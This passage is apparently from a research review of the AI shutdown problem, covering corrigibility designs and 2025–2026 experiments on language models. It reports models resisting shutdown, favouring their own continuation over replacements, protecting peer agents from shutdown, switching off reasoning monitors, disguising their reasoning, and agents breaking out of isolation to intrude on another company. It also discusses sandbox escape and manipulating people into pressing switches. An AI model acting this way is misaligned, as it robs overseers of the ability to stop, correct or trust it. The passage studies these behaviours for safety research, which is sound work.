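*Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson, describes how to turn almost any goal into one that an agent will let others change. The method first gives the agent a way to refuse any update to its goal, including a shutdown, without penalty. It then scores each action by predicting how well the agent would achieve the original goal if it took that action and refused all updates. The agent cares only about its immediate reward, which is this score plus a small bonus if it accepts updates.

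Suppose an agent can go straight to a target, passing a square that may trigger its shutdown, or make a detour to disable the signal. With a bonus of 2, the scores might be:

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept updates | 2 | 12 |
| Make the detour, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Make the detour, accept updates | 9 | 11 |

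The agent goes straight and accepts updates. It gains nothing from the detour because its prediction already assumes that it will refuse updates. Hudson proves that the transformed agent does as well as the original until someone requests an update (Theorem 3.1). But if the agent loses nothing by blocking updates, it has no firm reason not to block them. The same kind of tie arises with Holtman's stop button.

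The prediction also resembles Holtman's planning world and seems to share its weakness, because the agent may gain by preventing people from resisting a refusal that it will never make. Hudson's proof compares the agent's choices with and without a guarantee that its goal will survive official updates. It doesn't rule out influence that raises the predicted value in both cases.

Hudson extends the method to newly created agents in two ways. First, in the predicted case, the agent can refuse updates on behalf of its subagents and successors as well as itself. A stop function that people might use therefore doesn't lower the predicted value, although it seems to in Holtman's planning world. Second, Hudson adds a penalty, larger than any possible gain, for creating agents that don't accept updates or that go on to create others that don't. Hudson proves in Theorem 3.6 that an agent with this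 extended goal has no incentive to create such agents.

This would resolve the heavy-machinery example, because a saving of 0.1 units could not outweigh the penalty. But the theorem assumes that the designers already know which actions create such agents. Hudson suggests that, in the short term, they could approximate the list by including any action that trains a neural network on an unsuitable goal. That would miss ordinary control software and services the agent hires. Holtman faced the same difficulty with his engine factory and hobby club, where he had to define what an agent had created.

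### What the tests of the transformation covered

Hudson tested the basic method in two gridworlds. In one, an agent had to cross squares that each had a 90% chance of triggering shutdown, unless it first pressed a button to disable them. One square stood for an official shutdown request and another for an unofficial one. With both active, agents with the transformed goal accepted the official shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, close to the maximum, compared with 6% for standard agents. Agents that could only accept official requests never received one in this test, and disabled the official square in 62.5% of runs. This supports Hudson's claim that forbidding refusal encourages an agent to prevent the request.

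In the other gridworld, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit. Picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that made the agent avoid unripe fruit in future. Where fruit was most plentiful, transformed agents accepted about 98% of these updates, while standard agents accepted about 5%. Agents that couldn't refuse updates picked an average of 0.33 pieces of supervised unripe fruit, compared with 7.82 for standard agents. They had learned to avoid supervision, which let them escape correction without persuading anyone.

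In a third experiment, Hudson gave three language models 64 coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. Hudson told the models to cheat and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected cheating. When the models could switch off the monitor, they did so 73% of the time on average. When the prompt described the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

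The fall to 1% largely measures whether the models followed a direct instruction, because the new prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to actually disable it. The drop in disguised reasoning is more informative, though it came mostly from one model, Kimi-K2.5. None of the three experiments let an agent create another agent or persuade a person, so only the theorem supports Hudson's answer to the problem of successors.

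### Agents that are unsure what people want

The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, gives an agent a reason to value its off switch. The agent tries to serve a person's goals but is unsure what they are. If the person switches it off, it learns that its plan was probably bad.

Suppose the agent gives its plan a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a person who can tell good plans from bad ones is worth 6 on average, so the agent waits. The same reasoning would favour subagents that people can stop, and honest information that helps people judge them. This agent has a better motive than an indifferent one on both points.

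The agent's motive to wait for the person's decision weakens as it becomes more confident in its plan. If it's sure that the plan is worth 10, and the person wrongly stops good plans 5% of the time, waiting is worth 9.5 and acting immediately is worth 10. Nayebi cites a result by Garber and colleagues that giving the person more information, or the agent less, can also make the agent less willing to wait.

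The strongest objection is that the agent must already be trying to serve the person's real goals, which *Corrigibility Transformation* calls a difficult open problem. Carey's games show what can go wrong if the programmers describe those goals incorrectly.

### Agents that want to be shut down

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed in 2024 making shutdown the agent's goal. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops this idea. The agent's main goal is to shut itself down, and its secondary goal is to be useful if it can't. An agent too weak to reach its off switch therefore does its work, while one with dangerous abilities reaches the switch and stops.

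Conitzer places the agent inside two nested sandboxes, or closed computing environments. The inner one is weak enough for any dangerously capable agent to escape, and the off switch lies just outside it. The outer one is as strong as possible. In another version, people promise to shut the agent down after it does a reasonable job.

An agent that cannot reach its switch may manipulate people into pressing it, which is the danger behind the ban on causing a press. Conitzer proposes making every dangerous skill a way to open the inner sandbox. For example, the sandbox could open when anyone visits a certain website, so an agent able to manipulate people could get someone to visit it. Puzzles about what other people are thinking could also open it, provided they were easier than manipulating a real person. This replaces a harmful use of the skill with a mostly harmless one, but only if the designers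 judge the difficulty correctly.

Subagents are a danger here too. Conitzer warns that the agent might release other powerful AI systems before stopping, to make sure that its shutdown succeeds. Depending on how it reasons about similar agents, it might also help other AI systems shut themselves down, in the hope that they would do the same for it. He suggests a goal of shutting down quickly, gracefully and without outside help, but admits that such a goal may be hard to specify.

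Conitzer also gives an informal theorem that people following the plan would never create an agent able to manipulate them, release other AI systems or do anything else dangerous. It rests on four assumptions:

- For every dangerous set of abilities, a lower level is enough to leave the inner sandbox.
- People will test an agent between those two levels before they build a more powerful one.
- That agent will immediately leave the inner sandbox and press the button.
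- People will then stop building stronger agents.

The conclusion follows from these assumptions because the agent tested earlier serves as a warning. Conitzer offers the assumptions to show how much would have to go right. The last assumption is especially doubtful, since a company whose product keeps switching itself off has a strong reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

### Thorstad's challenge to the problem itself

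Thorstad asks whether the usual arguments show that designers need any of these schemes to prevent an existential catastrophe. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* explicitly leaves aside deception and manipulation in general, repairing safety measures, and preserving human control as a system changes. It keeps the requirement that an agent shouldn't try to prevent shutdown requests, so it still covers manipulation with that aim.

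Its main reply to Thornley's theorem distinguishes an agent's preferences before a request from its preferences after one. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. An AI agent might likewise prefer to keep running until people ask it to stop. The request could convince the agent that carrying on risks a catastrophe, as in the off-switch game, or the agent might care about respecting what people want.

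If Thorstad is right, Thornley's theorem alone doesn't show that agents would resist a clear and urgent request. Anyone who expects resistance also has to argue that the agent would misunderstand people's wishes or care little about them. But Thorstad's argument is less reassuring about subagents and manipulation, because both problems can arise before anyone makes a request. An agent may already have built machines that can't stop, and its overseers may never make the request if a misleading report has reassured them. The argument therefore doesn't show that an agent would preserve people's ability to stop everything it had set in motion.

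### How the approaches compare

| Approach | Subagents and successors | Influence on overseers | Support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference about length (Thornley) | Copies are neutral; other machines may lack a stop function | Won't pay to change when it stops; may mislead people for other gains | Proofs, gridworlds, two language models | Covers only the agent's own shutdown |
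| Ranked goals (Nayebi) | New agents inherit the goals by definition | Must ask permission and not lie; may leave things out | Proofs | Weak guarantees over many rounds |
| Corrigibility transformation (Hudson) | Large penalty for creating unsuitable agents | Won't pay to block updates; other influence remains possible | Proofs, two gridworlds, prompts for three language models | Designers must know which actions create such agents |
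| Uncertainty about human goals | Has a reason to keep them stoppable while unsure | Has a reason to consult people while unsure | Mathematical model | Fails if the programmers describe human goals wrongly |
| Shutdown as the goal (Conitzer) | May create others to make sure it stops | May manipulate people into pressing | Informal theorem | Designers must foresee every dangerous ability |

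## What can today's AI agents tell us about these predictions?

Soares and colleagues illustrated subagents in 2015 with the example of an agent programming construction machinery. Today's agents are mostly language models connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, and they routinely start other agents for parts of a job. People who run these systems now face the practical question of whether a stop order reaches those other agents.

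Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, describes a July 2026 test of cyber capabilities, run with reduced safeguards, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another began working together. About 700 of them broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion but didn't know where it came from, so it didn't know whom to ask to stop the agents themselves. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

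Whether delegated work stops when someone stops the parent agent depends on where that work runs. If a subagent runs inside the parent's process, ending the process ends both. If the parent has started a job on another machine or through an outside service, the job can continue until it finishes or someone finds and stops it. A task scheduled for next week may begin after the parent has been stopped. If the parent held the only record of what it had delegated, stopping it abruptly can make the remaining work harder to stop.

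A stop order sent as a message also depends on the parent agent obeying it and passing it on to its subagents. Recent studies have tested how language models respond to such orders, how they treat the shutdown of other agents, and what they do in situations involving their own successor.

### Do language models stop when told to?

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests. The team, which includes Thornley, took records of agents at work, inserted a shutdown request partway through, and observed what the model did next. They used seven models, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each record, for a total of 63,000 trials. The records came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work), and from real developers' sessions with a coding agent. The model could check a digital signature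 to find out whether the request came from its trusted operator.

Models failed to comply in 0.8% of the SWE-bench tests, 3.6% of the Terminal-Bench tests and 1.4% of the tests built on developers' sessions. These averages hide large differences between models. The team also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and another in which they planted a fake shutdown request in a file that the agent would read. The Terminal-Bench results were:

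| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

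A model that readily obeys genuine requests also tends to obey fake ones if it can't check who sent them. A subagent would have the same difficulty if its stop order arrived through its parent as ordinary text. The signature check helps a great deal, but in the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures to comply came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine.

Small failure rates also add up across a team. Suppose a parent has 20 subagents, and each decides independently whether to stop. If each has an 11.7% chance of carrying on, all 20 will stop only about 8% of the time. If the chance is 0.3%, all 20 will stop about 94% of the time.

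The models often gave a reason for carrying on. Some doubted the request was real, some put the task first, and some said they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 responded to a warning about its computing budget by trying to apply its fix before the budget ran out. These explanations may not be the real causes, and on SWE-bench about half of the non-compliant responses included no explanation.

### Survival or an unfinished task?

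The dispute over what causes this behaviour began with an earlier experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, found a way to continue in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

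Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, built a similar test at Google DeepMind with a stricter measure that counted anything except an immediate shutdown as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs without advance warning, and in 84% when the user had told it beforehand to allow a shutdown. It complied every time once the instructions said that shutdown took priority over the maths problems, even when they also said that a newer model would replace it. The clarified instructions also removed resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

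Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive does. In its written reasoning, Gemini often treated the shutdown notice as part of the puzzle. When the request came after the task was finished, all three models complied every time.

A commenter on their article replied that an agent that resists shutdown to finish its task is following exactly the reasoning that originally worried people. The DeepMind side answered that a goal given in an instruction is much easier to limit than one a model carries from task to task.

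For indifference designs, the commenter's point seems right. The paperclip agent also resists only to finish its work, and a compensation term is meant to cancel that motive. The DeepMind result is more relevant to whether anyone needs such a design, since a clear sentence in the instructions was enough to stop these models from resisting in this test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim this would work elsewhere, and Palisade's attempts at clearer wording didn't remove the resistance completely.

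Thorstad adds that continuing to solve maths problems harms nobody, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would do if continuing were catastrophic. He also points out that most of the persistent resistance came from one model, Grok 4.

All these tests measure obedience after a request arrives. As Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would get a perfect score. The tests therefore barely measure vigilance in Carey and Everitt's sense.

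### Would a parent stop its subagents?

In several of the designs discussed earlier, the overseers stop the parent and rely on it to stop the other agents. Yujin Potter and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models sometimes resist the shutdown of other AI agents, and resist more when they have worked well with those agents. The models resisted both openly, by refusing, and covertly.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication from the same year, tested five of the same models and found effects in the same direction in most scenarios, though their size matched less consistently. The new rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some of the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points.

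When the replication swapped the other agent for a human employee who would lose their job, four models protected the person about as much as they had protected the agent, so the behaviour doesn't seem to be loyalty to other AIs. More reasoning before acting increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In one small model, OLMo-3-7B, later stages of training changed the form of the resistance but hardly changed the amount.

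These experiments give a reason to doubt that a parent will always pass on a stop order, but it differs from the theory's reason. In Theorem 6, an agent leaves out a stop function because the function takes effort to build. In the experiments, the shutdown mechanism already existed, and some models acted to protect the agent it would have shut down.

### Would a model accept or build a successor?

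Replacement by a better system is another form of shutdown. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 23 models 1,000 invented upgrade decisions. Each model considered each decision twice with the same performance figures, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The replacement was always better on average, by up to 5 percentage points. The team counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when playing the old system, but recommended the new one when playing the replacement.

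This happened in more than 40% of scenarios for 13 of the 23 models. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Models changed sides most often when the replacement was only slightly better. They tended to mention switching costs only when they played the system in use. Describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system lowered the rate from 77% to 68% in one Qwen model and from 33% to 17% in its reasoning version.

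Part of the effect could come from models arguing for whichever side they had been given. To check this, the team asked models to judge as outsiders. Their verdicts agreed more with the replacement's side, which suggests that most of the bias came from being given the role of the system in use. However, one model often preferred to keep the old system even as an outsider when the improvement was small. A low rate isn't always reassuring, because in a separate test with real performance figures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by almost any rival, including weaker ones.

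Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, asked models how they would set up a successor. They trained versions of each of five open-weight models (models anyone can download) on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. The dialogues contained no wishes or plans. One version learned that "I" meant its weights, the numbers that training produces. Others learned that it meant a running process, a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences.

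The models then chose whether a more capable successor should be their own continuation, should take orders from them, or should follow the human operator:

| What the model learned that it was | Own continuation | Takes orders from the model | Follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Its weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| A running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Its model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
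| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

They also found that when an identical copy would take over the work, the untrained models approved their own shutdown and deletion 47% of the time, and the models trained to identify with a goal approved it 95% of the time. An agent may therefore accept shutdown readily because it expects the work to continue elsewhere. Such an agent would pass a test that records only whether the agent itself stops.

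These were hypothetical choices in a single message, and no model built anything. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the rates would vary between training runs.

### An experiment that would test the theory

None of these studies trained a model with an indifference design, so they can't show whether such a design works. They show how models behave by default or after other kinds of training. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) studies a different intervention, adjusting a small model's internal activity to shift its answers towards accepting shutdown. The language-model tests of Thornley's proposal and the corrigibility transformation come closer, but they didn't include a choice between stoppable and unstoppable subagents.

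A direct test of Theorem 6 could have four steps:

1. Researchers train an agent on simulated jobs in which it first chooses how to delegate the work and may later receive a stop order. They replay each job many times from just after the first choice, with and without the order. The average results give them the compensation term f, which they add to the agent's reward whenever the order comes.
2. They check that the training worked by letting the agent pay to prevent or hasten its own stop order. If it pays, it hasn't learned indifference, and its choice of subagents can't test the theorem.
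3. They offer it two subagents that do the same work, only one of which can be stopped. They vary the price of the stop function, the chance of a stop order and the harm that the unstoppable subagent would do after one.
4. They send the order and record whether all the work stops, as well as whether the parent does.

They would repeat this with agents trained under other designs. Suppose the job is worth 100 units if no order comes and a proper shutdown is worth 0. The highest price that each agent should be willing to pay for the stop function is then:

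| Design | 10% chance of an order, harm of 90 | 10% chance, harm of 9 | 50% chance, harm of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Full compensation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal indifference, equal weights | 90 | 9 | 9 |

If an agent with full compensation kept giving up reward for stop functions, Theorem 6 would be a poor predictor of how trained language models behave, perhaps because habits from earlier training outweighed the new reward. That would be good for safety, though further training might remove the habit.

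A test of whether a model includes a stop function would have to look like ordinary work, because a model that recognises a safety test might include one there and leave it out elsewhere. Biyani and colleagues asked other models to estimate how likely each record was to come from a test. Even before the shutdown request appeared, the average estimate was above 90% for the benchmark tasks, compared with 43% for the developers' sessions.

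### Stopping mechanisms outside the agent

Overseers can also avoid relying on the agent's motives by putting the means of stopping it outside the agent. The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on managing the risks of AI agents recommends that developers build shutdown and override mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent can't tamper with. These mechanisms should let people slow, pause, isolate or redirect an agent as well as shut it down. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs should also be responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary.

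The companion report only partly covers delegated agents. It recommends that when an agent delegates to subagents, whoever runs the system that coordinates them should maintain oversight along the whole chain. But it lists the governance of many interacting agents as an open problem, and leaves to future work how to retire agents safely, including how to end their subagents and background tasks.

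Perez argues that stopping an agentic system at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere. He proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop the system at each site where someone could halt it, and emergency powers to order a stop at the infrastructure level. Supervisors and independent evaluators would have a right to the evidence they need to decide when to stop a system, and further safeguards would apply if the stop failed.

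Perez's proposals fit delegated work better than a single button does, because a company that runs the machines can switch off a subagent whether or not the agent that created it cooperates. The proposals still depend on someone knowing which machines to switch off. Perez surveyed forty laws and other governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when a system could start again.

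A cloud provider's switch raises the same problem for an indifference design as a separate switch for the heavy machinery. If the compensation term doesn't cover the provider's switch, the agent has a reason to move its work beyond the provider's reach. The Singapore companion report covers agents that malfunction or that someone has misused or compromised. It leaves out this kind of risk, where agents work exactly as their engineers built them but pursue the wrong goals.
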